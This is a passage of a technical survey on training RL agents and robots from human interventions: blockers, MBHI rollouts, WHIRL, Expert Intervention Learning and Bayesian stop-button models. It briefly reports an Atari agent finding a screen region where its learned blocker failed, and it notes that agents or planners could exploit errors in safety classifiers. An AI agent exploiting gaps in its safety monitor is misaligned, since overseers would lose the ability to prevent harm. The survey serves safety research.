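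It is less clear that the model produced a safer blocker. Prakash and colleagues trained blockers for Island Navigation on 500 to 2,000 labelled steps, taken from either the model-based agent or a standard one, and tested them on held-out examples. The blockers trained on the model-based agent's data were about 20 percentage points more accurate on average. The researchers also report higher average recall (the share of unsafe actions a blocker catches) for these blockers, but their own figures don't support this, averaging 98% for the model-based data and 98.5% for the standard data. The gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. With 750 labelled steps, the blocker trained on the standard agent's data caught every unsafe action in the test, but its accuracy of 55% and precision of 52% imply that it also blocked nearly nine in ten safe ones.

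Even this improvement may have had little to do with prediction. Prakash and colleagues attribute it to the model-based agent exploring more randomly, which gave the blocker a better spread of examples. According to their schedule, the first 50 episodes were random exploration, and the person was present for the first 25. If the labels came from that stage, an agent acting at random without a model would have supplied the same data.

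The table also shows that a blocker can do well on a held-out test without greatly reducing catastrophes. Blockers trained on 1,000 steps had a recall of 96% or 100%, depending on the source of the data, yet adding a blocker to the standard agent in Island Navigation only reduced catastrophes from 188 to 157. This may be partly because a blocked agent survives to try again. But a blocker that misses at most 4% of unsafe actions in a test should still prevent more catastrophes than that, unless the agent meets situations that the test didn't cover.

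Both tasks are tiny. The grid has 16 squares and four moves, which makes only 64 state-action pairs. The table of blocked pairs that Abel and colleagues proposed would have handled these without a classifier. Fire and water are also local catastrophes that the agent can always avoid by stepping another way, so the experiment didn't test the case of the speeding car.

### Checking an imagined future

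Xu and colleagues moved the dynamics model into the safety check. Their system, MBHI, works out what a proposed action would lead to before the agent carries it out. A check of this kind starts from the real state $s_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$, and rolls them forward with the dynamics model $f$ and the agent's policy $\pi$:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+k+1} = f\big(\hat{s}_{t+k}, \pi(\hat{s}_{t+k})\big).$$

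After $H$ steps, a classifier $B$ that has learned from human blocking decisions looks at the whole imagined path, and the system rejects $a_t$ if

$$\max_{0 \le k \le H} B(\hat{s}_{t+k}, \hat{a}_{t+k}) > \tau,$$

where $\hat{a}_{t+k}$ is the action taken at that point on the path and $\tau$ is the threshold. With $H = 0$ this is the Atari blocker. With $H = 21$ it can stop a pupil at 90 km/h while the brakes can still prevent the crash.

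In MBHI, $B$ is an ensemble of classifiers. Separately trained networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and disagree elsewhere, so an ensemble is less likely than a single network to be confidently wrong. This protection is limited because classifiers that learn from the same labels share the gaps in those labels. When the imagined path reaches a catastrophe, MBHI blocks the action and uses MPC to find a safe one, whereas Prakash and colleagues used MPC to look for reward. A fixed replacement, such as "up" in Pong, would not work here because getting a fast car round a bend takes a sequence of actions.

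People again provided the labels. According to an appendix to the preprint, *Look Before You Leap* (2021), the overseer marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe and needed about a tenth of a second per label, for a total of about three to five hours. That works out to roughly 110,000 to 180,000 labels. The job was easy because the overseer didn't have to judge speeds or braking distances, which the dynamics model accounted for. If the car gets weaker brakes, engineers can therefore retrain the dynamics model and keep the labels, whereas a classifier that had learned an instructor's braking point would need new ones.

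Xu and colleagues report that MBHI had fewer catastrophes than the baselines on several safety tasks and needed less experience to learn. How well such a check works depends partly on which policy chooses the actions in the rollout. A rollout that follows the agent's own policy predicts what will happen if the agent carries on as usual, so it can predict a catastrophe that the agent could still avoid. An agent with a poor policy will therefore trigger the check in states where a better policy would be safe. *AnySafe* (2025) describes latent safety filters, which instead use the learned model to train a value function and a policy for staying safe.

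### How far the imagination can be trusted

A longer look-ahead catches mistakes earlier, but it also makes the prediction worse. Suppose the dynamics model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. The error after $k+1$ steps is then at most $L$ times the error after $k$ steps, plus $\varepsilon$, which adds up to

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

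With invented values of 1 cm for $\varepsilon$ and 1.1 for $L$, the worst-case error is 16 cm after 10 steps, 64 cm after 21 and more than 5 metres after 42. The warning is therefore least reliable for the fast car on the wet road, because that car needs the longest warning.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove that an agent can avoid unsafe states by planning a short time ahead, under certain assumptions and with a sufficiently accurate model. They assume the criterion for a safety violation is known. A blocker like MBHI has to learn that criterion from a person, so its classifier's errors add to those of the model.

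Those errors matter more in imagined states. The overseer labelled only states that the agent reached, but the classifier has to judge states that the model generated, some of which may be blurred or physically impossible. Judging more states also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe states and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 21 safe states about 19% of the time. Real errors come in clusters, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a threshold that works for single actions is probably too strict for long paths, and raising it lets more catastrophes through.

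The agent can make these problems worse. In Road Runner, the agent found a corner of the screen during training where the blocker failed. An agent under MBHI could exploit a mistake in either the classifier or the dynamics model. The planner that picks the replacement action can exploit the same mistakes, since it searches for action sequences that look safe according to the model.

### Predicted interventions on real robots

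*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) dealt with some of these errors by having the robot ask for help instead of replacing its action. The system predicts 200 ten-step futures for a robot arm. A classifier trained on the states just before human interventions scores these futures, and the system averages the scores. This check calls a person only if five of the last ten states look like failures, which filters out brief false alarms. A second check calls a person if the predicted states are too far from those in human demonstrations. In two simulated tasks, the checks worked better together than either did alone.

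With a person answering the monitor's calls for help, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at packing coffee pods and 82.9% at assembling gears by the third round of use, compared with 57.5% and 70% for an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger. But the monitor often disagreed with a watching human about when the robot was failing. The steps that both flagged made up only 20 to 32% of the steps that either flagged, though this was better than any competing method. Liu and colleagues also needed full human monitoring in the first round to obtain the labels, and used one person per task. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), a successor, used five operators, but both methods are best suited to slow tasks in which a person can easily correct mistakes.

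Newer monitors also predict what will happen, though not all of them learn from interventions. Before the robot touches the object, *ContactGuard* (2026) estimates the chance that a short sequence of actions will fail. *Foresight* (2026) learns only from whether whole runs succeeded or failed, so someone has to let some runs fail to train it.

The strongest recent study that does use interventions is *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, from September 2026. Its system, WHIRL, controls a robot arm with a 16-joint hand, and the operator takes over by pressing a pedal. A world model, which is a dynamics model that works on a compressed version of the camera images, predicts the next state, the reward, whether the run will end and the probability $\hat{p}$ that the operator will be in control at the next step. WHIRL doesn't block anything. It adjusts the policy towards actions with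 a high value of

$$\hat{r} - \hat{d} - 0.4\,\hat{p} - u,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, $\hat{d}$ the probability that the run ends, and $u$ the disagreement among five copies of the dynamics network. The researchers kept $\hat{p}$ out of the estimates of long-term return, because it predicts an operator's habits and does not measure real cost.

WHIRL predicts only one step ahead. The researchers found that longer rollouts compounded the model's errors on the hand and brought no benefit. One-step prediction still gives some warning, because the operator usually intervenes before the final failure.

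The researchers tested the trained robot on five tasks with the pedal switched off. It succeeded in 85 to 100% of attempts, compared with 60 to 83% for a version that learned from takeovers without a world model. In the drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control fell from 11.3% to 1.8% by the end of training. On two tasks, the researchers also trained a version with only the takeover term removed. It took longer to stop needing help, so the predicted takeovers contributed. They don't report success rates for that version, so it's unclear how much of the higher success came from the rest of the world model.

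Each method had one training run per task, and the only operator knew which method was running. The evidence is also weaker for the two drawer tasks, where chance could more easily explain the difference in success. The operator pressed the pedal only when the robot was about to leave its workspace, or when it had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip. That kept the labels consistent, but a program could have checked the workspace limits without human labels. The tests used the same objects and layouts as training, so they don't show whether the predictor would recognise danger with other objects or layouts.

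WHIRL contrasts its approach with Hi-WM, another 2026 system, in which the operator intervenes inside the world model. These interventions could provide the labels for imagined states that MBHI lacks, and mistakes made there cause no physical damage. However, the operator can only react to dangers that the model depicts, so if the model wrongly predicts a firm grip, there will be no intervention to learn from.

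## Expert Intervention Learning: takeovers as bounds on a value function

MBHI and WHIRL use a model of the world to link danger to the actions that lead to it. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) more crudely treats the last stretch of the robot's driving before a person takes over as bad, and everything earlier as good enough. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) presented the method at a robotics conference in *Learning from Interventions*, and the later article *Expert Intervention Learning* added proofs and another experiment. Spencer and colleagues argue that a robot needs advice everywhere if it has to act optimally everywhere, but that if it only has to be good enough, it only needs to learn where its behavior stops being good enough.

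### The good-enough region

EIL assumes that the expert has in mind a region $G$ of acceptable state-action pairs. While the robot stays in $G$, the expert leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves $G$, the expert takes over, steers it back and returns control. In a driving lesson, $G$ would contain every path through a bend that the instructor would accept.

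Under this assumption, a step without a takeover is evidence that the robot was in $G$. Spencer and colleagues presented the use of these steps, combined with the expert's corrections, as novel. A reviewer of their conference paper objected that researchers in interactive machine learning had long studied implicit feedback and had already modelled how its meaning varies between teachers. In the longer article, the team cites some of that work and calls its use of the robot's own driving unique among methods that learn from interventions. That claim is still too broad, because the Atari blocker also learned from the actions its overseer let pass. However, that overseer judged each action separately, while EIL gets its labels from takeovers of a moving robot, where nobody identifies which action was at fault.

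### From one episode to three constraints

The robot scores every available action with a learned function $Q(s,a)$ and picks the action with the lowest score. Spencer and colleagues call $Q$ an action-value function, but it doesn't estimate future reward or cost as it would in reinforcement learning. Whether a takeover counts against an earlier mistake depends on how the program divides the episode, not on $Q$ itself.

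There are three parts, and each puts a constraint on $Q$, where $B$ is a threshold that the designer fixes in advance:

| Part of the episode | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's driving up to the bad part | $Q(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\, Q(s,a) - B)$ |
| Last stretch before the takeover | $Q(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\, B - Q(s,a))$ |
| Expert's driving | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$ |

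These are hinge losses, which are zero on the right side of the boundary and grow in proportion to the error on the wrong side. The losses for good-enough and bad pairs make up the bounds loss, and the loss on the expert's driving is the imitation loss. Training minimizes the bounds loss plus $\lambda$ times the imitation loss.

The designer can also mark the start of the expert's driving as bad, since the car may still be in trouble then. This is consistent with the instruction to copy the expert, because EIL can represent a state as bad and the expert's action as the best one available. If the learner entered a bend too fast, for example, every action halfway round can score above $B$ while the expert's still scores lowest.

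Take a short episode with invented scores, $B = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and a bad part of two steps:

| Step | Who drives | Label | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | Good enough | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot | Good enough | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Robot | Good enough | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | Robot | Bad | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Robot | Bad | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | Expert, who steers left | Copy | left 0.3, straight −0.1, right 0.6 | 0.4 |

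The total loss is 1.0. At step 6 the robot would have gone straight, because "straight" has the lowest score. The expert chose "left", which scores 0.4 more than "straight" and so adds 0.4 to the loss. "Left" already scores less than "right", so that comparison adds nothing. Training will lower the score at step 2 and raise the score at step 4. At step 6 it will lower the score of "left" and raise that of "straight" until "left" scores less than "straight".

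All three published losses are also zero when $Q$ equals $B$ for every pair, which leaves the robot no basis for choosing an action. A working version needs something to rule out this solution, such as a margin. For example, the loss $\max(0,\, Q(s,a) - B + 1)$ for good-enough pairs is zero only when the score is at least 1 below the threshold.

### What the regret bound promises

Supervised learning normally assumes that the training data resemble the situations the system will face. Here, the robot's policy determines which states it reaches, so every policy update changes the data. Spencer and colleagues handle this the same way as DAgger, an older imitation method in which the expert labels every state the robot visits.

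They treat training as a series of rounds. In round $i$ the robot drives with parameters $\theta_i$, and the labels from that drive define a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$. The program then picks the parameters with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, which amounts to training on all the data collected. The average regret after $N$ rounds is

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta_i) - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

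Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single set of parameters, chosen with hindsight. The policies' average loss, each on its own driving, is therefore $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. The best of them can't be worse than the average, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\theta_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The regret $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$ if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere. Hinge losses have straight parts, so the loss needs an extra term, such as a penalty on large weights, to achieve this rate.

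Under the bound, one of the policies will do nearly as well on its own driving as the best fixed $Q$ does on all the data. This is of little use if no available $Q$ fits the labels, or if the labels are wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about DAgger, whose bounds depend on the lowest loss achievable at the visited states and don't guarantee performance with finite data.

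A low bounds loss also does not guarantee safe driving, because it only measures whether $Q$ scores the visited state-action pairs correctly. Suppose the robot enters a state where $Q$ puts every action above $B$, and the robot picks the action with the lowest value. If that action is indeed bad, the loss is zero even though the robot has left the good-enough region. $Q$ could be used to warn the expert, but the expert would still have to take over.

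### Stop signals and copied recoveries

The argument works for any loss, so Spencer and colleagues also apply it to the bounds loss alone. They conclude that the robot can learn a near-optimal policy from yes-or-no feedback, such as presses of an emergency stop, without any corrective driving.

"Near-optimal" here refers only to the bounds loss. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why this may not be enough to complete a task. If the supervisor stops every departure from the optimal action, only the optimal policy avoids all stops, but if the supervisor stops only one dangerous action in one state, many policies avoid them, including useless ones. In a lunar landing simulation, a program stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground altogether.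 It learned to land when it was also penalized for straying from an earlier policy that contained some information about the task.

This matters less when $Q$ is used only as a constraint on what to avoid. It is a problem for EIL without the imitation loss, because the robot also uses $Q$ to choose its actions.

Learning only from the expert's corrections has the opposite weakness. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the method closest to EIL, lets the expert take over whenever the car leaves what the expert considers a safe region, and adds only the expert's driving to the training data. The timing of takeovers helps to set a risk threshold but is not used to train the policy.

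In a small counterexample from Spencer and colleagues, the robot starts in a state where going right is fine and going left leads to a second state that the expert finds unacceptable. The expert then takes over and goes left. A policy that goes left in both states copies this recovery perfectly, so its imitation loss is zero, but it needs rescuing every time. HG-DAgger scores it the same as a policy that goes right at the start and never needs help. EIL scores it worse because it also penalizes entering the bad state. Similarly, a pupil who learned only from a driving instructor's recoveries might learn to get out of skids but not to avoid them.

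However, the counterexample leaves out HG-DAgger's initial training on demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues first trained their policy on 10,000 expert labels from ordinary driving, which would presumably show the expert going right in the first state. The example therefore shows that recoveries alone are not enough, but not that HG-DAgger fails when it starts from good demonstrations.

### The tenth-scale car

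Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step the car's controller chose one of 64 paths, each 15 steps (about 3 metres) long, and carried out its first steering command. The score $Q$ was a weighted sum of five features: whether the path crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, its distance from the nearest obstacle, its distance from a reference path, and a constant. The engineers had already defined boundaries and obstacles, so training only had to find the five weights.

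The car trained on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn separately, starting each run from about the same place. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration. In simulation, where a program with hand-tuned weights acted as the expert, EIL needed the least driving and the fewest expert samples.

On the real car, a human expert took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering, and tried to do so consistently. The table gives the results for the right turn. Behavioural cloning imitates complete demonstrations, and the robot doesn't drive during training. A sample is one time step, and the last two columns describe the policies after 24 runs of 70 steps.

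| Method | Expert samples until collision-free | All samples until collision-free | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much driving as EIL and 28% fewer expert samples. It also kept slightly further from obstacles, but EIL's steering was 38% less jerky. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger learning mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from smooth driving that the expert didn't interrupt.

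Smooth driving is useful but not necessarily safe. Behavioural cloning produced the smoothest policy and never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger did better in this experiment at learning quickly from takeovers to avoid them. The conference paper, *Learning from Interventions*, presented these results under a modest heading, which said that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. The later article has the same figures, but its heading calls implicit feedback a "clear performance boost".

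One reviewer thought the comparison might be unfair to HG-DAgger, which had used half as many samples. That objection doesn't apply to the jerkiness figures, because both methods had completed 24 runs when jerkiness was measured. Another reviewer suggested that EIL took longer because it was learning both to avoid collisions and to drive smoothly. That is plausible, but with one figure per method and no measure of spread, the difference could also be due to chance. The tests used the corner on which the car had trained, so they don't show whether the learned boundary would work at a different one.

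### How many steps to blame

The length of the bad part is a guess about when things went wrong. Spencer and colleagues set it by hand to the last 15 steps before a takeover. They chose 15 because the controller plans 15 steps ahead, so when it reaches a bad state, it has usually been heading there for about that long. They considered the expert's reaction time less important because it was usually much shorter. They didn't mark any of the expert's own driving as bad.

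In EIL, any mistake outside this blame window counts as approved. If a car goes wrong 5 metres before the takeover, the first 2 metres of the mistake count as approved because the window covers only the last 3. Reviewers asked how a badly chosen window would affect EIL, and one pointed out that the right length may vary between experts. Spencer and colleagues write that poor choices gradually reduce EIL's performance to about that of HG-DAgger, but they report no experiment with other lengths.

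Zhu and colleagues later found that EIL can do much worse than that. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps on data with late takeovers. Counting all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did counting everything outside the 5-step window as good. They settled on a version that treats only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. In a highway simulation with human experts, this version crashed or left the road in every run and covered about 130 units of distance, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. It also drove faster than HG-DAgger, which fits their explanation that late takeovers had made its cost function too optimistic. It did worse than HG-DAgger with a simulated expert and a humanoid robot too. At a roundabout, however, it crashed or left the road in 30% of runs, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger.

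This was a hard test, because the researchers asked the experts to tolerate more errors as training went on. It still shows that wrong approval can be worse than no information about the robot's own driving.

Zhu and colleagues' own method compares whole segments of driving instead of labelling the individual steps in the window. It learns a cost whose total is higher for a segment that ended in a takeover than for one that didn't. The experts' ratings of how late they took over help decide which segments to compare. The method's highway policy covered about 930 units and crashed or left the road in 34% of runs. That share rose to 58% when the researchers used much rougher ratings.

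Another option is to give the robot's steps before a takeover neither credit nor blame for the outcome. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) does this in a method that trains robots on the success or failure of whole runs. Only the steps the robot itself takes after the takeover get credit or blame. This avoids rewarding the mistakes that made the takeover necessary, but it also discards the warning that EIL tries to use.

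### Eager, passive and inconsistent experts

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert stepped in and compared the resulting policies after 200 steps of driving. A moderate expert worked best. An over-eager expert used more expert samples and kept the robot from making varied mistakes it could have learned from. At the extreme, the expert drives all the time and EIL becomes behavioural cloning. A very passive expert gave the robot almost no corrections or demonstrations, so it failed to learn.

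This is awkward for safety, because the expert who teaches best has to let the robot make some mistakes. That is acceptable with a model car in a hallway, but on a real road the instructor has good reason to intervene more readily than is best for teaching.

The later article added an experiment with an inconsistent expert, a neural network that drove in a simple racing game. The network often scored similar-looking states very differently, so its interventions were also inconsistent. At first, EIL and HG-DAgger needed fewer samples than DAgger to learn, but both then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues, who had planned a study with users, regard this as a good indication of how a novice human would affect the system, but a network's errors may differ from a person's.

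The regret bound helps explain why more data wouldn't remove this ceiling. Suppose an expert's takeovers mark the same state-action pair as bad 30% of the time and good enough the other 70%. With a margin of 1, the best score is 1 below the threshold, which gives a loss of 0 for the good labels and 2 for the bad ones, or 0.6 on average. This loss is part of $\varepsilon_N$, so it remains even when the regret reaches zero. The result is also worrying because, under $Q$, an action that the expert rejects 30% of the time now counts as good enough.

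Corrections can also be inconsistent. One reviewer gave the example of an expert who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Both routes are fine, but EIL then requires each action to score lower than the other in the same state. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses EIL's description of bad states to analyse when drivers take over. It doesn't train its driving function with this kind of learning, partly because these methods work well only when interventions are consistent.

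The good-enough region may also change over time. As another reviewer noted, an expert may accept a manoeuvre from a beginner and reject it later, or trust a good driver in a place where a bad one would be at risk. EIL cannot represent this, because $G$ depends only on the state and the action. Korkmaz and Bıyık similarly criticise earlier methods for using the absence of interventions without modelling why the expert did not intervene. They try to fill that gap with a probabilistic model of intervention timing.

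Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, which is the strongest evidence against a fixed region. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps over 24 runs, and the researchers used a separately trained policy to judge each action. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. If recent progress determines when people intervene, the same state and action can lead to a takeover in one run and not in another, and no choice of $G$ will fit both.

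The human corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions in the same states, so EIL would have learned to prefer suboptimal actions. But in these tasks a robot arm picked up and assembled objects, and a stalled arm is more a nuisance than a danger. People watching a car head for a wall may well react to the current state, which is closer to what EIL assumes.

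## Inferring danger from a stop button

Expert Intervention Learning can learn from a stop button alone, by treating the last few steps before each stop as bad. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) instead models the person who presses the button. The method specifies how likely a stop would be if certain states were dangerous, then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stops which states are dangerous.

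### How likely a stop is

The agent knows its reward but not the cost function $c(s,a)$, which is zero for harmless actions and grows with the danger. Each stop sends the agent back to its starting point. When the agent is in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, the probability of a stop is

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]\Big).$$

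The expectation adds up the danger ahead if the agent continues its current behavior. If the total is zero, the overseer never presses the button. With $\alpha$ at 1, the overseer presses it about 10% of the time when the total is 0.1, and about 95% of the time when the total is 3.

Both parameters describe the overseer's caution. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, a poster about the same work (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), calls $\alpha$ the supervisor's "worriedness". The discount $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the overseer looks, and it can differ from the agent's discount. A hazard ten steps away gets 11% of its full weight if $\gamma$ is 0.8, but 82% if $\gamma$ is 0.98, so an overseer with the higher value presses the button sooner.

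In the formula, $\pi$ is the policy the overseer believes the agent is following. Unlike Expert Intervention Learning, the model therefore allows for an instructor who stops a careless pupil at a speed that would be fine for a careful one.

However, $\alpha$ and $c$ appear only as a product. A nervous overseer watching mild hazards and a calm overseer watching severe ones would press the button equally often, so the agent can't distinguish them however many stops it observes. Poletti and colleagues fix $\alpha$ at 1, which sets the unit of danger. This affects behaviour because the agent maximizes its reward minus the estimated cost. If the real overseer is twice as worried as the model assumes, the estimated costs are twice as large, and the agent gives up more reward to avoid the same hazard. A budget, as in a CMDP, would at least let the designer set the tolerance separately.

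### One update by hand

Suppose three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row. The agent starts in A and moves one cell to the right at each step, finishing in C unless it is stopped. Exactly one cell is dangerous, with a cost of 2, and at first each cell is equally likely to be the dangerous one. In this example, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The overseer lets the agent pass through A and stops it in B.

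Suppose C is the dangerous cell. When the agent is in A, the danger is two steps ahead, so its discounted cost is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, and the overseer stays silent with probability $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. When the agent is in B, the discounted cost is 1, and the overseer presses the button with probability $1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$. Multiplying the two gives 0.38, the probability of this record if C is dangerous. The other cells work the same way:

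| Dangerous cell | Silence in A | Stop in B | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 45% |
| C | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 55% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three.

The agent was in B when the overseer stopped it, yet C is now the more likely hazard because the overseer did not intervene in A. If B were dangerous, the overseer would probably have stopped the agent earlier. Without the step in A, the stop would imply a 58% probability that the hazard is B and 42% that it is C. A classifier that treated the stop as a label would have marked B as unsafe.

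It therefore matters which steps without a stop the program keeps. Poletti and colleagues say their safe data comes from runs without a stop, but the algorithm on the poster stores every step at which no stop occurred, including earlier steps in runs that were later stopped.

The answer also depends on how cautious the program assumes the overseer is. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the overseer hardly looks beyond the current cell, and the same record gives an 80% probability that B is the hazard. A program that assumes the wrong $\gamma$ will infer the wrong location for the hazard, even with plenty of data.

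Cell A has a probability of exactly zero because the agent has already left it, and in this model the overseer never stops an agent for a danger behind it. A real overseer might have been reacting to A, one step late. The formula leaves out this delay, but it is easy to add. If 30% of the overseer's decisions take effect one step late, the stop in B could be a late response to A, and the probabilities become 25% for A, 39% for B and 37% for C. This update is less decisive, but it no longer rules out a cell that may be dangerous.

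False alarms cause the same problem. The model gives zero probability to a stop without danger ahead, so an impatient or accidental press forces it to infer a hazard somewhere on the agent's path. Adding a small constant probability of a stop for no reason would fix this.

### From three cells to a robot

A robot visits too many states to list, so Poletti and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, $c(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), c^* \rangle$, and estimate only the weights $c^*$. A stop in one state can then change the estimated danger in other states with similar features.

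Poletti and colleagues start from an exponential prior, under which small costs are more likely than large ones. For a single weight $c$, the prior density is proportional to $e^{-\lambda c}$. A step without a stop multiplies this density by $e^{-\alpha w c}$, where $w$ is the discounted amount of the weight's feature ahead of the agent. The result is another exponential, more concentrated near zero. A stop multiplies the density by $1 - e^{-\alpha w c}$, which is close to $\alpha w c$ when that product is small. This rules out a weight of zero and moves the peak to a positive value. The resulting density is roughly a Gamma distribution, the form they give for their posterior.

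When there are many weights, the method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which explores possible weights in small random steps. The algorithm always accepts a step towards more probable weights and sometimes accepts one towards less probable weights, so over time it visits weights in proportion to their probability. The agent then updates its policy using the new cost estimate, and the next round begins.

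The multiplication treats each step without an intervention as independent evidence of safety, so if the overseer looks away for a while, the estimated cost of whatever the agent was doing shrinks towards zero.

### Tests with a simulated overseer and with volunteers

Poletti and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. The agent, a point that could turn and move forwards or backwards, had to reach a goal on a plane with five fixed hazards. It first trained for 500 epochs to reach the goal quickly, without any instruction to avoid the hazards. It then had 100 interactions with a simulated overseer, which gave ten pieces of feedback each time.

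Afterwards, the agent earned about five times as much reward as the best-trained of three agents that had never received feedback, one of which had trained for 5,500 epochs. It also violated fewer constraints. Constraints normally reduce the reward an agent earns, so the size of the gain is surprising. According to the poster, the environment resets when the agent reaches a hazard. If this also applied to the other agents, they would have lost time for earning reward with every collision.

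That would make the test easier in another way. The features came from the agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward. Training encourages a critic to represent hazards that interrupt the reward, but its features could omit a hazard that harms bystanders without slowing the agent down. The method might then have no feature to attach the cost to.

The simulated overseer also pressed the button according to the formula above, with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that the inference can work when the model of the overseer has the right form, but it doesn't test whether people press the button according to this formula.

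The researchers surveyed 100 volunteers online. Each watched nine videos of an agent without safety training, which hit at most one hazard per video. The volunteers reported whether they would have stopped the agent and, if so, at which time step. The researchers compared these times with the model's for four of the videos, using four values of $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.98.

In three of the four videos, the median human stop was close to the model's prediction for at least one value of $\gamma$. In the second video, it was not close for any value. One possible reason is that the volunteers, who had to guess from the video what the agent would do, expected something different from what its policy did.

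Even the three successes are modest evidence. With four predictions per video, one may land near the median by luck. A useful model would need one value of $\gamma$ that works across videos for the same person. The median also doesn't show how much the volunteers differed. Someone who reports a time step for a video isn't under the same pressure as someone with a finger on the button, so the survey is a better test of how far ahead people look than of how late they react.

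### Why a person steps in, according to MILE

In MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, a person intervenes when their own action looks sufficiently better than what they expect from the robot. Using this idea for training seems to require the values $Q(s,a)$, which nobody has measured. The researchers get round this by assuming that the person is a noisy expert who picks actions with probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Taking logarithms gives

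$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'),$$

so differences in probability can stand in for differences in value. The program then trains two networks together. One is the robot's new policy, which plays the part of $\pi_h$, and the other is the person's mental model of the robot. Half of the loss measures how well the networks predict whether the person intervened at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the person's corrections. Silent steps contribute to the first half, so they shape the policy without the program having to copy the robot's actions in them.

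MILE and the stop model make different predictions when no action can avert the danger. Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards a wall, and neither the wheel nor the pedals make any difference. The stop model predicts that the overseer will almost certainly press the button, because there is a lot of danger ahead. MILE predicts that the overseer will probably leave the controls alone, because they can't do any better than the pupil. Each prediction suits the kind of intervention it describes, since a stop ends the run while a takeover only changes the driver.

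This also limits what MILE can contribute to a safety constraint. The equation above compares actions within one state, so anything that makes all of them equally bad cancels out. MILE can learn that braking is better than accelerating, but its policy doesn't show whether the car should have been in that state at all. It also doesn't separate danger from inefficiency, because a slow route and a risky one can both have a low $Q$. The stop model, by contrast, treats every stop as a sign of danger.

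On a real robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a hole, MILE succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three runs each, while the other imitation methods barely improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task. The participants controlled the arm about 30 to 40% of the time, and MILE predicted their interventions better than both a program that always predicted "no intervention" and an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. That network had only a few runs to learn from, so the result mainly shows that a model of the person helps when data are scarce. With thousands of runs, the network might predict interventions as well as MILE.

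The participants watched the robot three times before they began, which gave them a fair idea of its abilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık list an accurate mental model of the robot as one of their assumptions. They also acknowledge that MILE can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers. Like the stop formula, MILE would need an extra term for delay.

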